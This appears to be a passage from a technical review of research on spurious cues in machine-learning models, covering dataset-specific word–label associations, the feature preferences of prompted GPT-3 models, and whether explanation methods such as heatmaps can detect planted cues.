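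To check that the maps reflect particular datasets, they trained one classifier on a group of datasets and another on the same group without one of them. The difference between the two maps always matched the map of a classifier trained only on the missing dataset better than it matched the maps for the other datasets. They then tested a more realistic case, in which an investigator has only one classifier and wants to know whether a given dataset was in its training data. Comparing maps worked better than four existing methods on average across three groups of datasets, which covered emotions, medical texts and the native languages of people writing in English.

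This is good evidence that word–label associations specific to a dataset end up in a model's weights. It is less direct evidence that dataset statistics predict these associations, because the reference map comes from a second trained classifier rather than from word counts. An association in the weights may also have little effect on predictions for whole texts. The method requires access to the weights of a classifier with fixed labels, so Gobeajă and colleagues' results don't apply to a language model that answers questions in a prompt.

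In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied which of two equally predictive features a prompted model would use. Each prompt had 16 labelled examples in which both features fitted the labels perfectly. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on 1,200 examples in which the two features pointed to different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

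The January 2023 tests used two versions of GPT-3, the original davinci and text-davinci-002, which was trained further to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred sentiment to most alternatives, including length and the presence of the word "food". Neither had a clear preference between toxicity and the identity mentioned in a CivilComments comment. On MNLI and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, davinci tended to follow superficial features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 usually followed the intended task.

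The two features had the same correlation with the labels in every prompt, so the examples can't explain any of these preferences, which must come from earlier training. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have been trained on similar tasks. If so, a model could do well on the standard task because of that training and still rely on word overlap in an unfamiliar one.

They also tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature. The table gives the share of test examples on which each model followed that feature. The "intended" feature is the one the dataset was built for. The columns for the intended feature leave out the sentiment datasets, where both models already preferred it.

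| Change to the prompt | Intended feature, davinci | Intended feature, text-davinci-002 | Other feature, davinci | Other feature, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the feature | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Examples that fit only the chosen feature | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

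Instructions had almost no effect on davinci but a large effect on text-davinci-002. Still, text-davinci-002 kept following sentiment when an instruction told it to use punctuation and, in a separate test, when the examples were consistent only with punctuation. For this model, examples that contradicted the unwanted feature were often no more effective than changing the names of the labels. In fine-tuning, by contrast, such counterexamples are the main evidence against a cue.

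Both models are several generations old, and the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 shows how much these preferences can change with further training. So the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the method is easy to repeat. For a test-only benchmark, a builder can also compare a model's accuracy on questions where the shortcut gives the right answer with its accuracy on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong one. This comparison works regardless of the model's training data.

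### Planted cues and unsuspected ones

Researchers sometimes use explanation methods, such as heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, to find out what a model uses. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these methods work on models whose cues the researchers already knew. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in all the training images of one class. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

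To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class, added the cue, and measured the proportion of predictions that changed to the cue's class, which they call the spurious score. They counted a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. The spurious score measures how often adding a feature is enough to produce the label, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava's edits test whether removing a feature lowers the label's probability.

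Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations of the two kinds of model. They tested heatmaps, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to concepts chosen by the user, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. Heatmaps and the concept method could detect a cue that the investigator knew about and could easily see, such as the tag or the stripes. Both were less effective for the blurred background.

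None of the methods reliably revealed a cue that the investigator didn't already suspect. Someone who doesn't know about the hospital tag will probably examine ordinary X-rays without one, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The concept method has a similar limitation because the user must name the concept first. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting cues that the model didn't rely on.

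Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanation methods helped participants expose the faulty models if they hadn't been told about possible cues. For participants who had been told, only the concept method helped, and only when the cues were visible.

Explanation methods are therefore more useful for confirming that a model uses a suspected cue than for finding the cue. Simple counts can identify cues to suspect, as they would have identified the scanners' field strength in *SpurBreast*. If investigators can add the suspected cue to new images, they can then use the spurious score to test directly whether the model relies on it, without a heatmap.
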